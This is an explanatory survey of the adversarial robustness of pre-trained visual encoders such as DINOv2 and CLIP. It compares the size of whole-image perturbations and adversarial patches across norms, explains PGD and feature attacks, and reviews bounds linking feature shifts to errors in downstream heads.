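# Adversarial robustness of pre-trained visual encoders on downstream tasks: perturbation size, patch area and transfer learning

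## Encoders, downstream heads and what an attacker can reach

A pre-trained visual encoder is a neural network that turns an image into features, which are lists of numbers that describe what the image contains. Other software uses those features to name an object, outline a road, estimate the distance to a wall, find similar pictures or write a caption. Training a good encoder takes a huge image collection and a lot of computing power, so most developers download one and add a small component of their own. Adversarial robustness is the ability of such a system to keep giving correct outputs when someone has altered the input to make it fail. The alteration can be a faint change to every pixel (a whole-image perturbation) or a strong change inside one region (an adversarial patch).

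Reuse makes the encoder an attractive target. *Dithering Defense* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared encoder as a single point of failure, because a perturbation that corrupts its features can damage every task that depends on them.

### From pixels to features to an output

The encoder f, or backbone, maps an image x to an embedding f(x), which is one vector or a set of vectors. The downstream head g maps that embedding to the output for one task, so the system computes g(f(x)).

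For years the standard encoder was a convolutional network such as ResNet, in which each layer combines only neighbouring positions, so information crosses the image layer by layer. Most large encoders in current use are vision transformers, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). The network cuts an image of H × W pixels into squares of P × P pixels, which gives N = HW/P² squares; a 224 × 224 image with 16-pixel squares gives 196. It flattens each square and multiplies it by a learned matrix to produce an image token, a vector of 384 numbers in the small models and 1,024 in the large ones. The network then puts one extra vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence, adds a learned position vector to every token and passes all N + 1 tokens through a stack of layers. Each layer first mixes the tokens through self-attention, in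 which every token can draw on every other, and then processes each token separately. So, unlike a convolutional network, a vision transformer can carry information from one corner of the image to the opposite corner in its first layer.

Different tasks use different output vectors from the encoder. For classification, a single linear layer usually turns the class token into one score per class. For dense tasks, which need an output at every pixel, Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2024) train a linear layer on the image tokens in *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks*. For segmentation, this layer produces a coarse map of class scores, which they enlarge to the image's size. For depth estimation, they first attach the class token to each image token.

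Retrieval often has no trained head. The system in *When Does Geometric View Synthesis Help Wine Label Retrieval?* (2026) stores one embedding per wine label and ranks the labels by their cosine similarity or Euclidean distance to the embedding of the query photo. At the other extreme, vision-language models write captions and answer questions. PaliGemma, for example, feeds the output of its SigLIP encoder into Gemma, a language model much larger than the encoder. Some robot-control systems also use image tokens from an encoder.

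### What the main encoder families were trained to do

Encoders with the same architecture can differ a good deal, because their training objectives differ.

- SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues presented in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020), learns to give two randomly altered versions of one image similar embeddings and to keep those of different images apart.
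- MoCo has the same contrastive aim but compares the outputs of two networks, one of which is a slowly moving average of the other, as Giakoumoglou and Stathaki (2024) explain in *A review on discriminative self-supervised learning methods*.
- DINO trains a "student" network to match the output of a "teacher" network on different crops of the same image, without contrasting it against other images.
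- DINOv2 adds a second objective to this. In *DINOv2* (2023), Oquab, Darcet and colleagues hide some squares from the student and train it to predict the teacher's output for them, on 142 million curated images.
- CLIP, from *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), learns to match images with their texts, on 400 million pairs. SigLIP is a later variant with a cheaper loss function.

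Comparing the newest DINO model with SigLIP 2 helps show how much the training objective matters. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) reports results for several frozen encoders with linear heads. On ImageNet, the standard classification benchmark, the two models were nearly tied, with DINOv3 at 88.4% and SigLIP 2 at 89.1%. On ADE20k, a segmentation benchmark, DINOv3 scored 55.9 out of 100 and SigLIP 2 scored 42.7, which suggests that an encoder can be excellent at summarising an image but mediocre at describing its parts.

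This also shapes the evidence on attacks. Kowalczuk and colleagues wanted to compare classification, segmentation and depth on the same encoders, and found the features of SimCLR too weak for the two dense tasks. They used DINO and DINOv2 instead. Much of what researchers know about attacks across several tasks therefore comes from one family, while many of the earlier attacks on encoders used small convolutional networks and classification only. (Convolutional encoders are not just history, though: the DINOv3 release includes some.)

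### Three ways of reusing an encoder

Freezing the encoder and training only a head, often a single linear layer, takes the least compute. *PoseBench* (2026) describes this as the typical way to test what an encoder has learned, and it is also common in applications because one pass through the encoder can serve several heads. Freezing can reduce accuracy. *SIGMA* (2026) reports that object detection often suffers with frozen encoders, although Siméoni and colleagues claim state-of-the-art detection with a frozen DINOv3. Vision-language models provide another reason to freeze, as Belousov and colleagues warn that retraining the encoder risks breaking its learned match with language.

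Full fine-tuning continues training all the weights on the new task. Dosovitskiy and colleagues, for instance, replace the original head with a new linear layer that has one output per class, then train the whole network on the smaller downstream dataset.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a middle option between freezing the encoder and fine-tuning all of it. It keeps an original weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds, so the layer uses W + BA. For a 384 × 384 matrix and a rank of 8, this means training 6,144 new numbers instead of 147,456. An attacker who downloads the public encoder has an exact copy of a frozen encoder. With LoRA, the encoder in use differs from that download by a small correction, and with full fine-tuning, every weight can differ.

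### How projected gradient descent finds an adversarial example

An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has changed, within a limit called the attack budget, so that the system's output is wrong. A system's accuracy on ordinarily damaged images is a poor guide to its accuracy under attack. In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) tested a small frozen DINOv2 with a linear classifier that was right on 96.3% of images. Heavy JPEG compression lowered accuracy to 95.8% and rotating the image by a quarter turn lowered it to 88.5%, while a faint adversarial perturbation lowered it to zero.

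The usual way to compute one is projected gradient descent (PGD). Kowalczuk and colleagues give their settings in full, with a limit ε of 8/255, meaning that no pixel value may move by more than 8 of the 255 brightness steps:

1. Copy the image and add random noise of at most ε to every pixel value.
2. Run the copy through the network and compute a loss L, a number that grows as the output gets worse.
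3. Compute the gradient of L with respect to the pixels. For each pixel value it gives the direction of change that raises the loss.
4. Move every value one step α = 2/255 in that direction: x ← x + α · sign(∇L).
5. Clip. Wherever the total change exceeds ε, cut it back to ε, and keep all values within the valid range for an image.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5, twenty times in all.

If a pixel's original value is 100, noise might move it to 103, and three upward steps of 2 would then bring it to 109. Clipping returns it to 108, the most that the budget of 8 levels allows. Without clipping, twenty steps of 2 could move a pixel 40 levels, five times the limit.

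Everything else depends on the choice of loss. A task-specific attack uses the error of the head's output, such as the classification loss, and the gradient runs back through head and encoder. A feature attack ignores the head. Kowalczuk and colleagues maximise the distance ‖f(x_adv) − f(x)‖₂ between the embeddings of the altered and the original image, using the class token for classification and the image tokens for dense tasks. Pulfer and colleagues reduce the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, after subtracting the average embedding of a set of images. (The random noise in step 1 matters more here than it may seem. On the unchanged image the distance is zero, its minimum, and the gradient gives no useful direction.)

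### What the attacker knows

An attacker who has both the encoder and the head can compute every gradient. This full white-box case is the right worst case for testing a defence. In the black-box case, the attacker has neither and must either query the system repeatedly or compute the attack on a different encoder and hope that it transfers. Pulfer and colleagues found such transfer inconsistent. It was more likely between encoders of different sizes from the same family, but even there it often failed.

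The most important case for pre-trained encoders is the middle one, where the attacker has the encoder but not the head. It is realistic because the encoder's weights are public, while a company trains the head on its own data and has no reason to publish it. Oquab and colleagues, for example, released DINOv2 under the Apache 2.0 licence, and anyone can download it. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023) formalise this case in *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples*. Their attacker can buy or download the encoder but knows neither its training data nor the downstream task, and computes the attack on unrelated images. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) adds a defender who has no say over pre-training but complete control over fine-tuning. The attacker still has to work out which encoder the victim uses, but this is not much of an obstacle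 when only a handful of encoder families are popular.

Pulfer and colleagues measure how well an attack works without access to the downstream head. Their measure, relative efficiency, is the damage from a feature attack as a percentage of the damage from an attack through the head. With the small DINOv2, an attack through the segmentation head lowered the segmentation score from 81.4 to 9.2, a loss of 72.2 points. A feature attack on the image tokens lowered it to 11.6, a loss of 69.8 points, so its relative efficiency was 97% and keeping the head secret gave almost no protection here.

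### One image or many, any error or a chosen one

PGD as described above is a per-image attack, which computes a new perturbation for each image. A universal attack computes one perturbation δ in advance and applies it unchanged to every image, as x + δ. For a universal patch, Zhou and colleagues write x ⊙ (1 − m) + δ ⊙ m, where the mask m is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. Universal attacks are harder to find, since one pattern has to work on images the attacker has never seen, but they need no computation when used, as with a printed sticker.

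The second distinction is the attacker's aim. An untargeted attack succeeds when the output changes to anything else, while a targeted attack must produce an output the attacker chose. An encoder without a head has no class labels to target, so Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, use a "threat image" as the target. They train a generator network that makes a separate perturbation for each picture and moves the picture's embedding close to that of the threat image, so a downstream head should give nearly the same answer for both.

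On ten small ResNet encoders, the attack worked almost every time when the attacker's images and the victim's task both came from CIFAR10. When the task used animal photographs from another dataset, the average success rate fell to 61%. These encoders learned from tiny images, so the rates are weak evidence about a model like DINOv2. Lei and colleagues also argue that a single shared perturbation often fails because images vary so much. That is plausible for targeted attacks but too strong as a general claim, because untargeted universal perturbations succeeded on between 57% and 94% of images in one of the settings that Zhou and colleagues tested, depending on how the encoder had been trained.

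### How researchers measure the damage

Accuracy under attack is the share of attacked images that the system still classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of inputs on which the attack achieves its aim, so it means little unless the aim is stated. Zhou and colleagues count any change from the prediction on the clean image as a success, even if that prediction was already wrong. A targeted attack that pushes every image in a balanced ten-class dataset into one class has a 100% success rate, but the classifier is still right on the 10% of images that belong to that class, which is roughly the accuracy that Lei and colleagues report.

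Segmentation studies use mean intersection over union (mIoU). The IoU for a class is the number of pixels that both the prediction and the correct map assign to that class, divided by the number that at least one of them assigns to it. The mIoU is the average over classes, and a perfect prediction scores 100%.

Depth studies use root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and true distance. A lower RMSE is better, and it has no fixed maximum. Squaring gives large errors extra weight.

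Mean average precision (mAP) measures retrieval performance. At each correct result in a query's ranked list, precision is the share of results up to and including that one that are correct. The query's score is the average of these precisions, and mAP is the mean score over all queries.

Belousov and colleagues report all of these results under PGD with a limit of 3/255. The first four rows below are for a small DINOv2, and the last two are for PaliGemma. The attacks on classification, segmentation and depth used the head, while the others used only the encoder.

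| Task | Measure | Better | Clean | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Accuracy (%) | higher | 94.89 | 0.00 |
| Segmentation | mIoU (%) | higher | 79.26 | 10.50 |
| Depth estimation | RMSE (metres) | lower | 0.55 | 6.41 |
| Retrieval | mAP (%) | higher | 84.46 | 0.46 |
| Captioning | SPICE | higher | 24.85 | 12.24 |
| Yes/no questions | Accuracy (%) | higher | 95.94 | 82.44 |

SPICE compares the objects, attributes and relations in a generated caption with those in captions that people wrote. Ranking the tasks by the size of the drop would be a mistake. Guessing gets about half of balanced yes/no questions right, so accuracy there has much less room to fall than in classification, and a depth error in metres can't be compared directly with either.

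## How an attack budget is defined and compared

The attacks in the table above all changed each pixel value by at most 3/255. An adversarial patch can usually change pixel values by any amount, but only within a limited area of the image. Comparing the strength of the two kinds of attack therefore requires a common measure of size. Several exist, and which of two attacks is larger can depend on the measure used.

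### Norms, patch area and the two formulas

An image is a list of numbers, here scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A 224 × 224 colour image has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 of them. A perturbation δ is a list of the same length that holds the change to each number, and four norms are in common use for its size:

- L∞ is the largest single change, max |δᵢ|.
- L2 is the square root of the sum of squared changes, √(Σδᵢ²).
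- L1 is the sum of the absolute changes, Σ|δᵢ|.
- L0 is the number of values that change at all, however much they change.

The limit ε on a whole-image attack x + δ is an L∞ limit, since no entry of δ may exceed ε in absolute value. Shirian and Vadaei (2026) explain in *Don't Waste the Noise* that an L∞ limit restricts each entry separately, while an L1 limit is a shared budget that the attacker can divide unevenly among the entries.

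For a patch attack, the earlier mask formula becomes x ⊙ (1 − m) + p ⊙ m. Here p is the patch's contents, since δ now stands for the change to the image, and the values in p can usually be anything from 0 to 1. *InfraPatch* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which attacks vision-language models that work on infrared images, defines patch area as the number of pixels in the mask divided by HW, the number in the image, and uses a budget of about 5%. Some attacks have no fixed area. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025), which covers universal attacks against CLIP, learns a mask with values between 0 and 1 and adds a penalty that grows with the mask's L1 norm. The optimisation therefore determines the area, and readers know the budget only if the paper reports the final mask.

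A patch can also be written as a perturbation, δ = (p − x) ⊙ m, so all four norms apply to it. Their values depend on the image under the patch, so a white patch changes a night sky much more than it changes a snowfield.

### A 3% patch against a faint change everywhere

Zhou and colleagues set ε to 10/255 for their universal perturbations and the area to 3% for their universal patches. They concluded that downstream tasks are more vulnerable to patches than to perturbations, but they did not match the two budgets.

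A patch covering 3% of a 224 × 224 image contains about 1,505 pixels, or 4,515 values. Each value can always be changed by 0.5, because any number between 0 and 1 is at least 0.5 away from one end of the range. A patch that does this has an L2 size of 0.5 × √4,515 ≈ 33.6. A whole-image perturbation that changes each value by up to 10/255 has an L2 size of at most 10/255 × √150,528 ≈ 15.2.

| Measure | 10/255 at every value | 3% patch, 0.5 at every value | Larger |
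|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 0.039 | 0.5 | patch |
| L2 | 15.2 | 33.6 | patch |
| L1 | 5,903 | 2,258 | whole image |
| L0 | 150,528 | 4,515 | whole image |

The patch's L1 total, spread evenly over the image, is about 3.8/255 per value, well under half of what the whole-image attack is allowed.

L1 matters because of an argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results, so a perturbation δ changes its output by w · δ. Under an L∞ limit, the output changes most when every value moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. Each contribution is tiny, but the total grows with the number of values. If all the weights have the same magnitude, any perturbation whose signs match the weights changes the output by that magnitude times its L1 norm, so the patch has 38% of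 the effect of the whole-image perturbation. Even if the patch turned every value from black to white, instead of changing it by the assumed 0.5, it would only equal a whole-image change of 7.6/255.

Under the same assumption, the patch's larger L2 size is misleading. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) discusses an earlier theorem about attacks confined to some of the input's dimensions, in which the L2 size needed grows with √(all dimensions / available dimensions). For a patch covering 3% of the image, that factor is 5.8, so the patch would need an L2 size of about 88 to match a whole-image perturbation of size 15.2. Its actual size is 33.6, which is 38% of that, the same share as before.

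Real encoders break the assumption because their gradients are uneven. Even in a linear model, a patch has as much effect as a whole-image perturbation if the weights it covers are on average 2.6 times as large as those in the whole image. A change of 0.5 is also far too large for a linear approximation to be reliable, and in a vision transformer the patch can influence every other image token. The arithmetic therefore can't predict which attack is more effective, so comparing them requires experiments on the same encoders.

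This arithmetic can be used to check a comparison between attacks. A patch that covers a share a of the image and changes each value by d has the same L2 size as a whole-image change of √a × d, and the same L1 size as one of a × d. If d = 0.5 and the whole-image change is 10/255, the patch is larger in L2 once it covers about 0.6% of the image, but larger in L1 only above 7.8%. Between those two areas, which attack has the larger budget depends on the norm. The claim that patches are stronger is therefore meaningful only if the author says what was held equal, whether that is L1 size, L2 size, visibility to a person, or nothing.

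Comparisons between norms can be wrong by much more than this. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) tests a defence under an L∞ limit of 8/255 and an L2 limit of 64/255, and calls these "comparable nominal budgets". On a 224 × 224 image, the L∞ limit allows a perturbation with an L2 size of up to 12.2, while the L2 limit is 0.25, nearly 50 times smaller. Spread evenly, the L2 budget changes each value by about a sixth of one brightness step. This small budget seems a better explanation for the weaker L2 attack than the paper's, which is that the L2 constraint spreads the change over all pixels. An L2 limit of 64/255 would let a single value move by 64 steps.

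### Signal-to-noise ratio, and why equal ε can hide unequal budgets

Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) measures distortion in decibels:

PSNR = 20 · log₁₀(255 / r)

Here r is the root mean squared change, in brightness steps of 1/255. It equals the L2 size divided by the square root of the number of values, so PSNR and L2 rank perturbations of one image the same way, except that a higher PSNR means a smaller change. An attack that moves every value by 8/255 has r = 8 and a PSNR of about 30 dB. A minimum PSNR of 40 dB limits r to 255/100 = 2.55, less than a third of the r in that attack.

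Pulfer and colleagues give both numbers. Their attack has an ε of 8/255, but they also set a target of 40 dB so that they can compare attacks at equal distortion, and the second limit is much the tighter one. If some values moved by the full 8 steps and the rest stayed put, only about one value in ten could move. (Their printed formula combines 255² with pixel values between 0 and 1. Read literally, it would allow an average change larger than the whole brightness range, so they must have meant both on the same scale.)

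The table converts the limits of four studies into the largest root mean squared change that each allows.

| Study | Stated limit | Largest r (steps of 1/255) | PSNR at that r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulfer and colleagues | 8/255 and 40 dB | 2.55 | 40.0 dB |
| Belousov and colleagues | 3/255 | 3 | 38.6 dB |
| Kowalczuk and colleagues | 8/255 | 8 | 30.1 dB |
| Zhou and colleagues | 10/255 | 10 | 28.1 dB |

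Pulfer and colleagues use an ε similar to that of Kowalczuk and colleagues, but their effective budget is much closer to that of Belousov and colleagues.

These budgets are upper limits, and an attack may use less. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) checks its stored images and reports that the largest change was exactly 8/255 for every model and dataset. This shows that at least one value reached the limit, but not how many did. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, measure the spread directly. Their "effective support" is the squared L1 norm divided by the squared L2 norm. When all the changes are equally large, it equals the number of changed values, so in the example above it is 150,528 for the whole-image perturbation and 4,515 for the patch. It falls when a few large changes dominate.

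### Budgets that limit two things at once

Some attacks limit both the area and the strength of the perturbation. Ai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs*, divide the image into 49 cells and alter at most four of them, or 8% of the area, with ε = 16/255. If ε limits the change from the original pixels, every perturbation allowed under this budget is also allowed in a whole-image attack with the same ε, so the best whole-image attack is at least as strong as the best patch attack.

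Yet Ai and colleagues found that whole-image noise at the same ε did worse and took about twice as many queries. Both can be true, because their attacker sees only the model's text answers and has to search by trial and error, and searching four cells involves far fewer numbers than searching the whole image. Their result is therefore about how easily an attacker with few queries finds a good perturbation, and it doesn't carry over to an attacker who has the encoder's gradients. The budget itself is also in some doubt, because their algorithm starts by replacing a cell's contents with noise. If ε limits that noise instead of the change from the original, the patch could alter pixels by much more than 16 steps.

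Shirian and colleagues combine an L1 budget B with a cap c on the change to each value, and use B = 20 for ImageNet. Without a cap, an attacker could use the whole budget to change 20 values from black to white. With a cap of 4/255, using the whole budget means changing at least 1,275 values. In each of the 18 combinations of attack, standard classifier and dataset, the attack kept at least 95% of its uncapped success rate under some cap of 32/255 or lower, so these attacks did not depend much on large individual changes.

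A measured success rate is a lower bound on what a budget allows, because the optimiser can miss the most effective perturbations. In one experiment, a cap of 4/255 raised an attack's success against a vision transformer from 63.5% to 67.3%, although every perturbation the cap permits was also available without it. Without the cap, the optimiser had missed better perturbations in the larger set. The gap between measured and worst-case success can also differ between two budgets. The way an attack enforces its limit matters as well. Applying the cap at every step kept up to 88 percentage points more success than running the attack uncapped and clipping the result, because clipping removes part of the perturbation when the optimiser can no longer adjust the rest to compensate.

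An attacker can distribute the same budget over an image in different ways. Shirian and Vadaei allow an average change of 4/255 per value, with a separate cap for each location that averages 12/255. The total change is close to that of the 3% patch in the example, but the caps force the attack to spread it over about a third of the image. When they directed the change towards places with large gradients on the clean image, the success rate was 2.5 to 17.7 percentage points higher than that of the best of three comparable attacks under the same limits. They tested classifiers trained to resist attacks, so the size of the gain may differ for pre-trained encoders with new heads.

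### What resizing and cropping do to a budget

Software usually resizes an image before the encoder receives it, which changes some measures but not others. If it doubles the width and height by copying each pixel into a 2 × 2 block, L∞, PSNR and patch area stay the same, L2 doubles, and L1 and L0 quadruple. Raw L1 and L2 limits therefore only make sense together with an image size. An ε of 10/255 allows an L2 size of up to 15.2 on a 224 × 224 image but only 2.2 on a 32 × 32 CIFAR10 image. An average per value, like the L1 limit of Shirian and Vadaei, avoids this problem.

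Shrinking an image weakens faint noise more than it weakens a patch made of large blocks of colour. If the software averages each 2 × 2 block into one pixel, neighbouring changes with opposite signs cancel. When the signs are independent, the root mean squared change halves and PSNR rises by 6 dB, so noise that started at 8/255 everywhere reaches the encoder with r = 4. The patch keeps nearly all its strength, and its share of the image stays the same apart from blurring at the edges. Pulfer and colleagues acknowledge that their whole-image attack is not resilient to resizing and flipping, which they expect to limit its real-world impact. However, an attacker who knows the resizing method can include it in the gradient computation and optimise the attack for the resized image.

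Cropping changes the percentage of the image that a patch covers. A common procedure resizes an image to 256 × 256 and keeps the central 224 × 224. A patch near the middle that covers 3% of the resized image then covers 3.9% of the crop. A patch of the same size in the bottom right corner, where Zhou and colleagues put theirs, would lose its outer edges and cover only 1.6%. Hu and colleagues deal with this by recording the area after preprocessing.

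### Why neither ε nor area measures visibility

Carlini and Wagner (2016) cautioned in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that no distance measure matches human judgements of similarity perfectly, but many papers still treat a small ε as proof that people can't see the change. Researchers also disagree on what counts as a large perturbation. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) showed 330 survey participants an image at 8/255 as its example of a highly perturbed one. In *RAID* (2025), a dataset of attacked images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, 8/255 is the mildest of three levels.

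Tests with people suggest that ε affects how noticeable an attack is but leaves much of the variation unexplained. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), participants looked for altered images in a mix of 25 attacked and 25 clean ones. They flagged 42% of the attacked images at ε = 16/255 and 27% at 8/255. In another test, ten participants each picked the 20 most altered images out of 40, all attacked at ε = 16/255 using four methods. They picked 84% of the images from one method but only about 30% of those from two others. These percentages rank the methods but aren't detection rates, since the test included no clean images. ε can't explain the difference between methods because it was the same for all four.

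At lower strengths, people may be no better than chance at detecting a perturbation. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) showed 26 volunteers pairs of face photographs and asked which was altered, with "both images are the same" as a third option. At a strength of 4/255, they were wrong 65% of the time, compared with 67% expected from random guessing among the three answers.

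Automatic measures are a poor substitute for such tests. The popular LPIPS measure compares two images through the features of a trained network, and a higher score means a larger difference. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* reports a mean LPIPS of 0.067 for its attacks at 8/255. Trimming an image by two pixels and resizing it scored slightly higher, at 0.074, though few people would notice the change. *SCOOTER* (2025) compared several measures with human ratings, and even the one that agreed best rarely had a correlation above 0.3. It studied attacks that can recolour or otherwise rework an image, so agreement may be better for ordinary noise.

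Patch area has the same weakness because it doesn't account for contrast, position or surroundings. *X-Transfer Attacks* says its mask penalty keeps the patch small and hard to notice, but the penalty acts only on size. Ai and colleagues argue that their patches are less noticeable than whole-image noise because most of the picture stays untouched. That is plausible at 16/255, but much less so for a patch with no limit on its strength. Such a patch may be obvious to anyone who looks at the image, though the attack can still succeed if the patch passes for an ordinary sticker or nobody is looking.

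## How perturbation strength moves features and changes outputs

A pixel budget limits how much an attacker can change the image, but the downstream head receives only the embedding. The damage from a whole-image perturbation therefore depends on how far it moves the embedding and how far the embedding must move to change the head's output.

### Distance between embeddings, and why centring matters

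A feature attack looks for the perturbation δ that solves this problem:

maximise d(f(x), f(x + δ)) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here d measures how different two embeddings are. The usual choices are the Euclidean distance and the cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine similarity and depends only on the angle between the embeddings. If an attack doubled an embedding's length without changing its direction, the cosine distance would be zero, although a linear head's scores would change.

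Many encoders scale every embedding to length 1, so it makes no difference whether Euclidean distance or cosine similarity is used to measure how far a perturbation moves an embedding. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the identity ‖a − b‖² = 2 − 2cos(a, b), which holds for any two vectors of length 1. A perturbation that maximises Euclidean distance therefore also minimises cosine similarity.

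Cosine similarity can understate the effect of an attack when all embeddings share a large common part. Suppose the average embedding is (10, 0) and one image's is (10, 1). An attack that changes the image's embedding to (10, −1) reverses its difference from the average, yet the cosine similarity falls only from 1 to 0.98. If the attacker subtracts the average first, the two vectors become (0, 1) and (0, −1), and their similarity is −1.

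Pulfer and colleagues centre the embeddings for this reason, and found that the average embeddings of several encoders lie far from zero. Centring made the attack only slightly stronger. Among four encoders, the largest effect was on MAE, which learns by reconstructing hidden parts of images. Centring lowered its accuracy under attack from 9.2% to 6.2%, and DINOv2's from 0.4% to 0.2%.

The layer that the attack targets matters far more. On the small DINOv2, an attack on the class token in the last of the twelve layers lowered accuracy from 96.3% to 7.5%, while the same attack on the sixth layer left it at 91.1%. Attacking the eleventh layer lowered accuracy slightly further, to 6.2%, even though it moved the final class token less, to a cosine similarity of about 0 instead of −0.8. A larger shift does not always do more damage, because a head responds to some directions more than to others.

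### From a pixel change to a changed answer

For a small perturbation, the encoder behaves almost like a linear function:

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Jδ

The matrix J is the encoder's Jacobian. It has one row for each number in the embedding and one column for each pixel value, and each entry gives the rate at which that number changes with that pixel value. For an embedding of 384 numbers and a 224 × 224 colour image, J is 384 × 150,528.

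If δ is ε times a pattern s whose entries lie between −1 and 1, the embedding shifts by Δf ≈ εJs. The same pattern produces the largest shift for every small ε, so doubling ε doubles that shift.

A linear head gives class i the score wᵢ · f(x) + bᵢ. If the head currently chooses class i, its margin over class j is the difference between the two scores. The answer can change to j only when

(wⱼ − wᵢ) · Δf > margin

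In a two-dimensional example, the embedding is f(x) = (3, 1), with wᵢ = (1, 0), wⱼ = (0, 1) and no biases. The scores are 3 and 1, so the margin is 2. If an attack moves the embedding by (−0.4, 0.3) for every 1/255 of ε, each such step reduces the margin by 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, because wⱼ − wᵢ = (−1, 1). The margin is still 0.6 at 2/255, and the prediction changes at about 2.9/255, when the margin reaches zero.

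A shift of (0.3, 0.4) per step has the same length, 0.5, but removes only 0.1 from the margin, so the answer would not change until 20/255. A task-specific attack uses the head's weights to find shifts that remove more of the margin. A feature attack maximises only the length of the shift, so it could find either kind. It probably succeeds so often because most heads have many classes, so a long shift in almost any direction gives some other class the highest score.

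### Why success curves are S-shaped

Each image has a threshold, the smallest ε at which the model's answer changes. In the linear approximation, this threshold is the margin divided by the amount the attack reduces it per unit of ε. The attack success rate at a given ε is the share of images whose answer changes, which equals the share with thresholds at or below that ε.

The table uses invented numbers. Margins follow a bell curve with an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The attack reduces the margin by 0.7 per step on encoder A and by 0.35 per step on encoder B.

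| ε (steps of 1/255) | Success on A | Success on B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | under 0.1% |
| 2 | 12% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 58% | 3% |
| 4 | 95% | 12% |
| 6 | 100% | 58% |
| 8 | 100% | 95% |

Few images usually have very small margins, so the curve of attack success against ε starts flat. It rises steeply around the thresholds at which most images fail, then flattens once nearly all of them have failed. But if a head's predictions are uncertain for many images, many margins are close to zero and success climbs from the smallest ε.

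### The bound of Nern and colleagues

*On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks* (Nern, Georgi and colleagues, 2022) formalizes this reasoning in two theorems. Both assume a linear head but allow any encoder and any pre-training method.

The classification theorem guarantees that no perturbation within the budget changes the answer i if, for every allowed δ,

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖₂ ≤ the smallest value, over all other classes j, of (margin over j) / ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖₂

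The proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which implies that (wⱼ − wᵢ) · Δf is at most ‖wⱼ − wᵢ‖ × ‖Δf‖. If that product is below the margin for every j, no other class can score higher than i.

In the two-number example, the right-hand side is 2/√2 ≈ 1.41. If the longest shift any perturbation can cause is 0.5 per step, the guarantee holds up to about 2.8/255. The first shift changed the answer at 2.9/255, just above that bound. The second changed it only at 20/255. The bound is about seven times smaller than that because the inequality assumes every shift points straight at the nearest boundary.

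The other theorem covers regression as well as classification. With probability at least 1 − q,

average rise in loss under attack ≤ C₁ · L(W) · S + C₂ · √(ln(2/q) / 2n)

S, which Nern and colleagues call the adversarial sensitivity score, is the largest feature shift that the budget allows, averaged over n sample images. Computing it requires neither labels nor a head. L(W) measures the size of the head's weights, which is a reason to keep them small. The theorem assumes that the loss changes at most C₁ times as fast as the scores, that it stays between 0 and C₂, and that the n images are drawn independently from the same source as the images the system will process. For the usual classification loss, C₁ is 2 and L(W) is the length of the longest weight vector.

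Their experiments show how loose both bounds are. One experiment used a convolutional encoder trained to resist attacks on CIFAR-100, with a new linear head for CIFAR-10 and ε = 8/255. The model still classified 42.2% of images correctly under attack, but only 13.4% met the condition in the classification theorem. The attack raised the loss by 0.74, while the first term of the other bound was 2 × 4.4 × 0.98 ≈ 8.6.

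The theorem uses the largest possible shift, which nobody can compute for a big network. Nern and colleagues estimated it with 20 steps of PGD, which can miss larger shifts, so an image that meets the measured condition has no strict guarantee. Every such image withstood the attacks in their tests, but those attacks also used PGD.

The sensitivity score seems more useful as a warning. For an ImageNet encoder at ε = 1/255, it was 1.27 on ImageNet images, 15.7 on enlarged CIFAR-10 images and 53.2 on enlarged Fashion-MNIST clothing images. Accuracy under attack was 16% on CIFAR-10 and zero on Fashion-MNIST, although clean accuracy was around 90% on both. The score applies only while the encoder stays frozen, because fine-tuning changes f.

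Pre-training affects how small the score can be. *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (2024) proves that, in a simplified network with one hidden layer, ordinary pre-training can produce features that leave the downstream model fragile. Adversarial pre-training makes the downstream model robust, but only if the features it learns meet further conditions.

### Measured curves

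Nern and colleagues also tested the CIFAR-100 encoder at higher perturbation strengths. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 70.9% without an attack to 42.2% at 8/255, 18.4% at 16/255 and 6.6% at 24/255. This encoder's training included attacks at 8/255, and encoders trained without attacks fail at much lower strengths.

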